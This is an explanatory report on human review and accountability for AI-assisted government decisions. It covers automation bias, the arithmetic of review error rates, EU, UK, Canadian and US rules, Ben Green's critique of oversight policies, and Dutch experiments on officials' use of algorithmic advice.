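# Human Review and Accountability for AI-Assisted Government Decisions

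## What human review of AI-assisted decisions means

Human review of an AI-assisted decision means that a person examines a computer system's output, before or after it takes effect, and can change it. Governments use these systems to sort letters from the public, rank emergency calls and set benefit levels. Because the systems can make errors, governments usually assign an official to review the output. These officials' daily work varies widely.

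*Consult*, an official record that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in May 2025, describes a tool for civil servants handling public consultations with more than a thousand replies. The software labels each reply as for or against the proposal, drafts a list of topics, merges duplicates and assigns topics to replies. A civil servant reviews the resulting charts and themes, edits any she disagrees with and writes the consultation report.

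*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that dispatchers in two Swedish regions used when several patients were waiting for one free ambulance. When the dispatcher pressed a button, the tool marked the patient with the highest predicted risk, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it was low. The dispatcher then conferred with the nurses who had assessed the patients and sent the ambulance to whoever seemed to need it most.

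In Australia, an assessor interviews an older person who wants help to keep living at home and enters the answers in the government's Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then returns one of eight funding levels, worth from about A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. The assessor cannot override the algorithm. Yet in emails that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law, officials state that a human "assessment delegate" decides the level.

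### The systems

The Australian tool is a rules-based algorithm, which means it applies rules written by people and does not learn them from data. ANAO, the national audit office, describes it that way, and HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site, reported that the health department insists it is not artificial intelligence. Two people with the same recorded answers get the same level, and someone with the full rules could in principle work out why. A mistake in a rule also recurs in every case the rule applies to.

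The Swedish ranking comes from a machine-learning model, which bases its predictions on patterns learned from past data. The model uses 2,367 predictors, of which 1,432 represent words and word pairs in the free-text notes and 861 represent particular answers to triage questions. Nobody could retrace that calculation by hand while a patient waits. The same dispatch centres also run a rules-based system that structures the nurse's interview and helps set the call's priority, so one decision about an ambulance can involve both kinds of software.

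Consult relies on a large language model (LLM), a machine-learning model that processes and generates text. Its output is easy to read because it is in ordinary words. Verifying it is slow, because someone has to go back to the replies to check whether the list of themes has left anything out.

Whether the aged-care tool counts as AI matters less here than it might seem, because an official who has to accept or reject a result she did not work out herself has much the same problem whether the system follows fixed rules or learns. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, covers both kinds of system.

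### Where the reviewer stands

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify the reviewer's role with a causal test of whether there would be a decision if the person did nothing. A person is a "gate" if no decision happens without their approval, so they have to approve each case. A person is a "switch" if the output takes effect by default but they can stop or alter it. The two designs can look nearly identical on a screen (one button to approve, or one button to veto within a minute), but a reviewer who falls behind holds up decisions in the first design and lets them through in the second. Baum and Laux read European law as requiring both, a gate in its data protection rules and a switch in the AI Act.

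The Swedish dispatcher is a gate. The Australian delegate is also one on paper, but a delegate who must follow the algorithm's result cannot block it. Baum and Laux say that a person who has to click "approve" on every case without using judgement is not overseeing anything. The EDPS calls oversight meaningful only if it improves the decisions, and borrows the term "quasi-automation" for cases where a human formally decides but in effect follows the system.

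Some reviewers check only samples, through a daily log or a weekly audit, and never see most cases. The sampled decisions have usually taken effect already. The reviewers' findings can prompt someone to change a setting or retrain the model, which helps later applicants but not those whose cases were already decided. If the agency holds back a batch of decisions until the check is done, the reviewer can still stop an individual error. Baum and Laux class this kind of review with live monitoring.

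Finally, a person may review a decision only on appeal. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional law, gives the example of online platforms in the EU, where software may make the initial decision to remove a post, but qualified staff must be available to handle complaints. Appeals rely on the people affected to find errors. The Hindustan Times article points out that older Australians who want to contest their funding level often do not know the reasoning behind the score. People who received too much also have little reason to complain, so appeals mostly reveal cases where someone received too little.

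An agency can fill several of these positions at once. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue for at least three layers of oversight, in which one person corrects single outputs, another watches for patterns across many cases, and a compliance officer enforces the regulations. How much oversight a decision needs depends partly on the stakes. In its guidance, the EDPS (2026) asks for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights is high, and accepts lighter forms elsewhere.

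### Bias, aversion and accountability

A reviewer overrides the system by replacing its output with a different decision. The adherence rate is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the system's recommendation. This rate is easy to count but also to misread, since a good reviewer should agree with the system when its output is correct.

Automation bias is relying on a system's output despite signs that it is wrong, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Researchers call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). A dispatcher commits an error of commission if she sends the ambulance to the patient the system marked even though the nurse's notes describe worse symptoms in the other patient. The civil servant makes an error of omission if hundreds of replies complain about a deadline but her report leaves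 the complaint out because the software did not list it as a theme.

The usual measure of automation bias captures only part of the problem. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes how researchers record a person's own judgement, show them the system's output, and count the correct first judgements that a wrong output overturns. This isolates errors of commission, but it misses problems that nobody noticed at either stage. It also requires a first judgement, which an official who starts from the summary never forms. Expertise offers limited protection. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both novices and veterans.

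Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject a system's advice when following it would give better results. False alarms often cause this, according to *Trusting the Tool*. Algorithm aversion is also hard to identify from outside, because a reviewer who overrides the system may just be doing her job. Asking people whether they trust the system does not reliably show whether they use it. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) reviewed the research on AI in government in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* and found officials who used an algorithm they distrusted and others who did not use one they trusted.

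The same review found some evidence of selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or prior belief. Zerilli and his co-authors call this the "just like I thought" phenomenon. For example, a fraud investigator might accept a high risk score for a claimant from a district she already suspects but double-check the same score for a claimant from her own district, and her overall adherence rate would still look normal.

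Accountability, unlike review, means that a named person or body must explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A minister can be accountable for thousands of decisions she never saw, and an assessor who cannot change a funding level may still have to defend it to the person it affects. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that makes people responsible for harm without giving them the power to prevent it, and the EDPS says that putting a human in the process should not be a way to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. Accountability seems to help when people do have that power. Zerilli and colleagues report that it can make officials less likely to accept an algorithm's output without question.

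### The arithmetic of review

Whether review reduces errors depends on three quantities. Suppose the system errs in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of its errors, and spoils a share *f* of its correct outputs by changing them to something wrong. The error rate after review is then

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term counts the system's errors that survive, the second the errors that the reviewer adds.

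Human review can lower one system's error rate but raise that of a more accurate system. For example, a hypothetical reviewer might correct 40% of a system's errors and wrongly change 2% of its correct outputs. If the system errs in 10% of cases, 100 of 1,000 decisions start out wrong. The reviewer fixes 40 of them but introduces 18 errors among the other 900, which cuts the error rate from 10% to 7.8%. If the system errs in only 2% of cases, the reviewer fixes 8 of the 20 errors but introduces about 20 among the 980 correct outputs, which raises the error rate from 2% to about 3.2%.

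| | System errs in 10% of cases | System errs in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review, per 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 40 | 8 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer spoils | 18 | about 20 |
| Wrong after review, per 1,000 | 78 | about 32 |

The break-even point, where corrections equal spoiled outputs, is *e* = *f*/(*d* + *f*), or about 4.8% for this reviewer. Below that error rate, she does more harm than good unless she becomes more careful about what she changes. With the 2% system, she would have to spoil fewer than 8 of the 980 correct outputs. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that operators should be barred from interfering with the output of systems that perform substantially better than people. The formula supports this only when a reviewed system is compared with an unreviewed one. An official working without any system might be wrong in 15% of cases,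 and the reviewed system's 3.2% error rate would then be a large improvement.

An error is corrected only if it reaches a reviewer and the reviewer then fixes it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food-benefit programme, models these steps separately. The AI flags possible errors in benefit cases, and people review them. In the central setting, the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect and reviewers correct 80% of those, so *d*, the share of errors corrected, is 64% for detectable errors and zero for the rest. With review of flagged cases alone, 17 jurisdictions would reach the target if reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors they saw, and 21 would if reviewers corrected all of them. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised those figures to 24 and 27. An appeal involves the same two steps, except that the applicant flags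 the error.

An average can also hide differences in error rates between groups. Suppose selective adherence leads the reviewer in the first example to correct 60% of the errors about one group and 20% of those about another group of the same size. She still corrects 40% on average, and the overall error rate is still 7.8%, but the rate is 5.8% for the first group and 9.8% for the second.

Review also takes time, which the formula leaves out. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a case where fully checking a financial brief takes 27 minutes and a missed error leads to 10 hours of lost time. If the check always finds the error, checking every brief saves time on average once the error rate exceeds 4.5% (27 minutes divided by 600). If the check found only 40% of errors, the threshold would be 11.25% by the same reasoning.

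All this assumes that each case has one right answer, but many government tasks have no single right answer. When policy advisers assigned themes to consultation replies in a test of Consult, they agreed with each other only 62% of the time. A later test, Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), found that the tool's choices matched the reviewers' choices more closely than the reviewers' choices matched one another. In such work an "error" may be only a difference of opinion, and *e* depends on whose opinion the testers treat as correct. The formula also counts all errors equally, whether someone waits a few extra days or loses a year of care.

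A second assumption, that *d* and *f* stay the same when *e* changes, is probably false. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) quotes an earlier review's finding that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets. So the reviewer with the 2% system may well catch fewer than 40% of its errors. She may also override the system less often. If *d* fell to 20% and *f* to 0.5%, the error rate after review would be about 2.1%, almost the same as without review. The formula gives only the error rate, and the number of errors also depends on the volume of decisions. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, an agency's screening halves the error rate while applications triple, so harmful approvals go up by half.

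Even so, most of the evidence on human review can be read as an estimate of *e*, *d*, *f* or some mixture of them. Accuracy tests estimate *e*. Experiments that plant known errors come closest to estimating *d* and *f*. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos disputed 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If every dispute had changed the outcome, review would have helped only where the AI was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. But the experts revised their own ratings about as often after a correct AI rating (17%) as after a wrong one (21%), so studies need to measure separately whether reviewers notice an error and whether they act on it.

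Working offices usually record the total number of overrides, which includes both good and bad ones. The reviewer in the first example overrides 58 of 1,000 decisions, and 40 of those overrides are corrections. With the better system, she overrides about 28, of which 8 are corrections. Her adherence rate rises from about 94% to about 97%, but an auditor could not tell from either figure whether she had made the decisions better or worse.

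## What the rules ask of reviewers, and the case that people cannot do it

Most laws on automated decisions put strict limits on decisions that a computer makes alone, but have far fewer rules for decisions that an official makes with a computer's help. How many decisions the strict limits cover therefore depends on how much an official has to do before the law treats a decision as hers.

### European data protection law

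Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and protects the person's rights. A benefits office would normally need an authorising law, since a claimant has no contract with it and is hardly free to refuse consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

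An agency might hope to avoid all this by having an official confirm each result. The leading case on how far that can work is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the CJEU, the EU's top court. Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

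The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have owed the woman no explanation, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know how the score worked. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Any national law that authorises automated decisions must let people obtain human intervention and challenge the result.

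The ruling concerned private lending, but its reasoning seems to cover a fraud score that an agency buys from a contractor and that its investigators nearly always follow. Its meaning is less clear for a score that an agency calculates itself, because the Court stressed the risk of a gap in legal protection when three parties are involved. The Court also did not say how often a bank must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it. A high adherence rate is the natural evidence, but a careful reviewer would also follow an accurate system's scores most of the time.

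Article 22 is still in force in the EU (EdLaw, *Automated individual decision-making*), but its wording may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, says they would move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The digital rights network EDRi found that the member states' first compromise draft appeared to drop the change to Article 22, and welcomed this (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members have their own position, according to The Brussels Times (*New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

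### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 regulates the system and the organisation that uses it, even when an official makes the final decision. Its strictest duties short of a ban apply to the "high-risk" uses listed in an annex. The annex includes systems that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending ambulances, police or fire crews, or triage emergency patients. The Swedish dispatch tool fits that description.

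The AI Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. Under its recitals, software that only carries out rules written by humans does not count as AI. An algorithm like the one that sets Australian home-care funding could therefore fall outside the Act and still come under Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers any automated processing of personal data.

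Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, in this context usually the government agency, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Under Article 27, public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most of the listed systems, and describe in that assessment how human oversight will work.

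The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that this division of labour does not match the causes of the problem. The provider has the duty to enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs at the agency, where motivation and organisation contribute to it as well as software design. A provider that puts a warning on the screen still cannot give a benefits officer more time per case. They also point out that the duty concerns awareness, and that the Act does not directly regulate the risk of bias. Even this duty is hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to show that a reviewer relied too much on the output, and for many decisions nobody can say what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. They suggest that the technical standards now in preparation should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

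None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) noted that March. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records a provisional deal on 7 May to fix new dates, including for the duty to tell people when a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to listed uses such as benefits and emergency calls, and the second to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

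### Britain, Canada and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. These reverse the default, so an organisation may now make significant decisions by computer alone as long as it tells people about them and lets them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnicity or political opinions. Critics objected to this distinction while the law was still a bill. Computer Weekly's opinion article *Everything, everywhere, all at once* pointed out that ordinary data can stand in for sensitive data. Durham police once used a tool that predicted reoffending from 34 categories of data, including two kinds of postcode.

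Under British law, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The law does not specify how much time or what information a reviewer needs, but a minister can set out in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. Computer Weekly describes a tool at the Department for Work and Pensions that suggests matching profiles for claims to a sickness benefit. The department says that an agent reviews each case and decides, but it acknowledges in its own risk assessment that the agent's decision could become less meaningful if she simply accepts the suggestion.

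An Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruling on Uber gives some idea of what courts look for in human review. The court found that Uber had dismissed drivers without meaningful human input, even though employees had taken part. Those employees did not necessarily know enough to change the outcome, and the drivers had no way to appeal.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, requires more human involvement when the stakes are higher. A department answers a questionnaire about its planned system, and the score determines which of four impact levels applies. At the two lower levels the system can decide without direct human involvement, but at the two upper levels the process must include points where people can intervene, and a human must make the final decision. The government has revised the directive several times since 2019 but has kept the four levels.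 A department therefore has to judge the stakes before it knows how much review it needs, whereas under the European and British laws, the first question is whether a human took part.

The US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies in April 2025. It calls a use of AI "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even with human oversight. Agencies must test such systems in advance, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, provide suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements.

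Much of what governments do with AI falls outside these rules because it does not decide anything about a particular person, such as whether they keep a benefit or how long they wait for an ambulance. Consult, for example, only assigns consultation replies to themes. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention consultations, and Canada's directive covers decisions about individual clients. Most flood forecasts and evidence summaries also fall outside the rules. Data protection law still covers personal details in the replies, and British public bodies have a separate legal duty to consider consultation replies. But none of the rules above sets out how carefully a civil servant must check the list of themes.

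### Green's survey of 41 policies

All these rules assume that a suitable person can catch the system's mistakes. Ben Green of the University of Michigan disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight. Twenty-three were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten were manuals, policies and court rulings on two controversial American applications: risk scores in criminal justice, and a tool that helps child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families to investigate. Green found the documents through legislation, research and news reports, so they are not a random sample. He uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces a particular result.

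Twenty of the documents, like Article 22, restrict decisions that a system makes alone. Kenya, Argentina and South Africa have such laws. Most also let a person ask for human intervention after the decision.

Another 14 documents insist on human discretion, including Canada's directive and all ten American documents on risk tools. Allegheny County, for example, stressed that supervisors had "full discretion" over which calls to follow up. The developer of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, told staff to override the score when their professional judgement differed.

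The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" human input. A Washington State law requires it for high-impact decisions that use facial recognition. Britain's privacy regulator warned that a decision does not escape Article 22 just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green draws three requirements from them. The reviewer must be able to disagree with the system, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information without relying on its output.

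### Green's two objections

Green's first objection is that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. Restrictions on solely automated decisions miss most of the controversial cases, because a judge or social worker already makes the final decision in those cases. The restrictions also give agencies a reason to add a person who only rubber-stamps decisions. A right to human intervention after a decision puts the burden on people who may not know they have that right, and the harm may already have happened.

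Green argues that discretion does not solve the problem either, because people tend to use it badly. He cites experiments in which people followed wrong advice and rejected good advice, and American court records in which judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants. Some of those judges were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. On "meaningful" review, he cites studies in which explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong, and others in which automation bias persisted after training.

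Green takes the argument behind this evidence from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". An agency adopts a system because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to check the system. Judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one, especially if it is unclear how the system works.

Green's second objection is that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt systems that should not be used. Officials can answer any complaint about errors or bias by saying that a human decides. He illustrates this with *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS risk scores when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that there is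 no reason to use a score if it may accompany only sentences the judge would have reached anyway. If it is supposed to improve sentencing, it has to change some sentences, and he argues that the court should then have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

This objection would stand even if reviewers were excellent. Some critics oppose police facial recognition because they object to surveillance, and a reviewer who removed every false match would only make the surveillance more effective.

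### Institutional oversight

Green wants agencies to show, in two stages, that a system is suitable before they use it for high-stakes decisions. He does not conclude that they should remove the reviewer and let the algorithm decide.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report to justify its plan. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the system was. For the others, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far independent tests support the algorithm. "Trustworthy" here describes the test results and the openness of the system, and has nothing to do with whether staff happen to trust it. Green combines the two considerations in a grid:

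| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm less trustworthy | Mainly or only humans decide; the algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only humans decide |
| Algorithm more trustworthy | The algorithm mainly or entirely decides | Mainly or only humans decide; the algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

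On this grid, if deciding someone's home-care funding requires close attention to their circumstances, an assessor should be able to change the level an algorithm sets, even if the algorithm is well tested.

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests cheap laboratory experiments with members of the public, followed by experiments with the officials who would use the system. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring overrides for problems such as racial disparities.

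In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body has to approve it before the system goes live. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. For state and federal agencies, he suggests a version of the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and explains how it responded to them.

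The AI Act requires a rights assessment before use, and American rules require an impact assessment before use. But an agency can describe its human oversight under Article 27 of the AI Act without showing that reviewers catch errors, and no elected body has to approve the result.

### When review can work

Green's first objection is stronger against policies that assume oversight will work than as a general claim about what people can do. Some of his own sources contain evidence against the general claim. One study found that Allegheny County's staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and in some experiments results improved when people made a preliminary judgement before seeing the system's advice. Green accepts that better design could help and says that how far it can improve oversight is an open empirical question.

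A reviewer can also improve results while being less accurate than the system overall, as long as she corrects more outputs than she spoils. A caseworker who predicts worse than a model on average may still know that a claimant's file belongs to someone else with the same name. Bainbridge's argument explains why such corrections may be rare, but finding out whether bad ones outnumber them requires measurement.

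Measuring whether an override is "detrimental" requires a standard, which for many decisions depends on what the decision is supposed to achieve. The judges who detained more people than the algorithm recommended may have overestimated the danger, or they may have cared about something the score left out. The harsher treatment of Black defendants with equal scores is harder to defend with either explanation.

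Green seems to undervalue appeals, treating human intervention after a decision as little more than another chance to override the algorithm. But under Article 22 the affected person can also express her point of view, so the reviewer may learn of a medical letter or a change in income that the system never had. Experiments in which the reviewer and the system see the same data provide little evidence about such appeals. Green is still right that many people never appeal.

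Research since Green's survey has tried to identify the conditions under which oversight works. Gaube and colleagues measure its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Oversight can do this in three increasingly demanding ways: a person may take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, find and correct individual errors, or work with the system so that together they outperform either alone. A policy meant to achieve the third may achieve only the first. For example, an ambulance dispatcher who can switch to manual ranking during an outage provides some protection even if she rarely spots a wrong prediction.

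For any of these, the organisation has to explicitly assign someone to the job and train her for it. Gaube and colleagues add that intervening takes both the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to change the result. Other conditions depend on the software, such as whether it shows how uncertain a prediction is, and on the workplace, such as how much time is available and whether staff know who is responsible for what. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, cite research in which automation bias increased when people had several tasks at once or when checking the output was complicated, and other work suggesting that having too little to do can also make people careless. An agency could therefore meet every formal requirement on training and authority and still make the review ineffective by giving each official 200 cases a day.

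This framework answers Green only in part. It lists plausible conditions, but that list is not evidence that an agency meeting them will catch enough errors. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that oversight can fail easily and can add new errors and biases. But their layers of oversight extend beyond single outputs, whereas Green's first objection concerns a person judging one output at a time. The two positions are closer than they look, because Green's institutional oversight would also move much of the work away from frontline staff.

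Green's own proposal needs testing too. A laboratory experiment may last an hour, but over-reliance can develop over months as officials get used to a system that is usually right. Participants who know they are in a study may also check more carefully than staff with a queue of cases. Monitoring after launch is therefore at least as important as the experiments. Public approval is also a limited safeguard, because a council can approve a poor system and its vote could then be used to answer critics, as the human reviewer was in *Loomis*. Green concedes that good public participation remains an open challenge.

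### Who takes the blame

When review fails, the reviewer often takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that title. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even though the operator may have had little control over what happened.

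Green gives an example from Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. All three companies behind the technology blamed how officers had conducted the investigation. On national television, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

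The officers could certainly have investigated more thoroughly, but Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers. They chose the system and decided to use it in the American city with the largest share of Black residents, though the technology was known to have low accuracy on Black faces. By the chief's own account, the system was wrong 96% of the time.

An agency can also prepare its defence before anything goes wrong. Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to help decide what support to offer job seekers. The service praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when people raised concerns, it described the result as a mere "second opinion" that a human had to review. Green argues that having both descriptions lets managers credit the system when things go well and blame the employee when they do not.

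The law spreads responsibility more widely than this, but it leaves gaps. The AI Act makes the provider responsible for designing a system that people can oversee, and the agency responsible for choosing and supporting the reviewers. After an error, the provider can say that the agency gave its staff too little time, and the agency can say that the screen hid the warning signs. SCHUFA similarly argued that its clients took the decisions, but the Court did not let it pass all responsibility to the banks. The GDPR also makes the organisation in control of the data responsible for showing that it follows the rules, and this duty does not pass to the frontline official who approves a decision.

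An agency usually answers to a minister, who answers to parliament. The minister may not know how a model weighs its inputs, but she can find out whether anyone tested it, how many cases each reviewer handles and whether reviewers can reject its recommendations. These are matters of staffing and procurement, for which ministers and senior officials have long been accountable. The public inquiry into Robodebt, the Australian scheme that used automated calculations to raise unlawful welfare debts, examined the conduct of senior officials and ministers in this way.

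Green would still hold reviewers accountable, but how accountable would depend on whether the agency should have been using the system at all and whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to catch the error. A dispatcher who ignores a nurse's clear warning has failed to do something she could have done, whereas an Australian assessor who passes on a funding level she cannot change has not, even if her name is on the letter.

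### Automation bias in court

Someone who loses a benefit after a careless review may be able to challenge the decision in court. In Britain the usual route is judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not normally whether it made the best choice. The claim is against the public body or minister, so the claimant does not have to show that a particular official was to blame. Kazim and Tomlinson found that courts had not yet applied the principles of judicial review to automation bias, but identified several that could apply.

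Officials must take relevant considerations into account. If a risk score leaves out a claimant's recent illness, and an official who relies on the score also overlooks the illness, the claimant could argue that the official ignored a relevant fact, though courts interpret this ground of challenge fairly narrowly. Using a score for the wrong purpose could also be unlawful. If an agency built a tool to decide which files to read first and officials then treat a high score as a reason to refuse, they may be relying on an irrelevant consideration or making an error of fact.

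Another principle forbids officials to "fetter their discretion", which means restricting their own judgement where the law expects them to use it. Kazim and Tomlinson cite *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970). The housing minister had refused permission to extract gravel from farmland under a policy of refusing whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let a colleague decide. An official who follows a computer's recommendation without thinking about it is in a similar position.

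A decision-maker also has a duty to take reasonable steps to learn the facts she needs. Kazim and Tomlinson trace this duty of inquiry to the *Tameside* case of the 1970s. A caseworker who reads only the system's summary, when the file contains evidence that contradicts it, might breach this duty even if everything in the summary is accurate. This duty may become more important as officials get more of their information from LLMs, because a summary can leave out a fact without any sign that something is missing.

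In the easier cases, the claimant does not have to mention automation bias. If the decision letter shows that the official overlooked the illness, the court can rule on that omission, whatever caused it. Cases that depend on a pattern are harder. Kazim and Tomlinson imagine a triage system in which everyone flagged as high risk receives an adverse decision. The claimant would have to show that officials had stopped thinking for themselves, which few officials will admit. The pattern alone does not prove this, since the flags might all have been correct. A court would need further evidence, such as files that plainly contradicted the flags officials followed, or records showing that officials approved complex cases within seconds.

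Such evidence can help a claimant only if the government collects it in enough detail and she can obtain it. Kazim and Tomlinson warn that neither is guaranteed. Since February 2024, Britain has required central departments to publish information about their algorithmic tools. About a year later, Computer Weekly counted 47 records in the public register.

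## Experiments on how officials use AI advice

Green's first objection is a claim about how people behave, so researchers can test it. They usually give participants invented cases with advice about each one. They tell a randomly chosen group that the advice comes from an algorithm, and tell the rest that the same advice comes from a human expert. If the first group follows it more often, the label is the likely reason. The researchers also make some of the advice wrong, or add evidence that contradicts it, because agreeing with good advice does not show whether someone would notice bad advice.

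Experiments can test whether people treat an algorithm differently from a person by changing who the advice is said to come from. Researchers can also plant errors in the advice to measure how many mistakes people miss, which an agency needs to know before it relies on human review.

### Three Dutch studies

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments from the Netherlands. Participants played members of a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and the other half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

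The three scores were always 4, 6 and 8. The teacher who scored 4 had a positive or mixed written assessment, and one of the other two had the negative assessment. So anyone who dismissed the teacher who scored 4 was following the score against the written evidence. The task resembles the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithm's score despite a good record.

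Participants in the first two studies, in February and March 2020, were ordinary citizens. They are realistic decision-makers here because Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers. Participants in the third study, in February 2021, were civil servants from ministries, local government, the police and other public bodies. The table gives the share of participants who followed the score.

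| | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Study 2: 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Study 3: 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most people dismissed the teacher with the worst written assessment. Among citizens, the source of the score made no significant difference, even with the first two studies combined. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no automation bias.

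These experiments tested for automation bias, defined as extra deference to an algorithm compared with a person. The combined sample of citizens was large enough to reliably detect a gap of about five percentage points, but the experiments might have missed a smaller one. People can also defer equally to bad advice from both sources. Suppose officials accept 60% of an algorithm's wrong recommendations and 60% of a consultant's. An experiment like this would find no automation bias, but the officials would still leave 60% of the algorithm's errors uncorrected, and claimants could lose benefits as a result.

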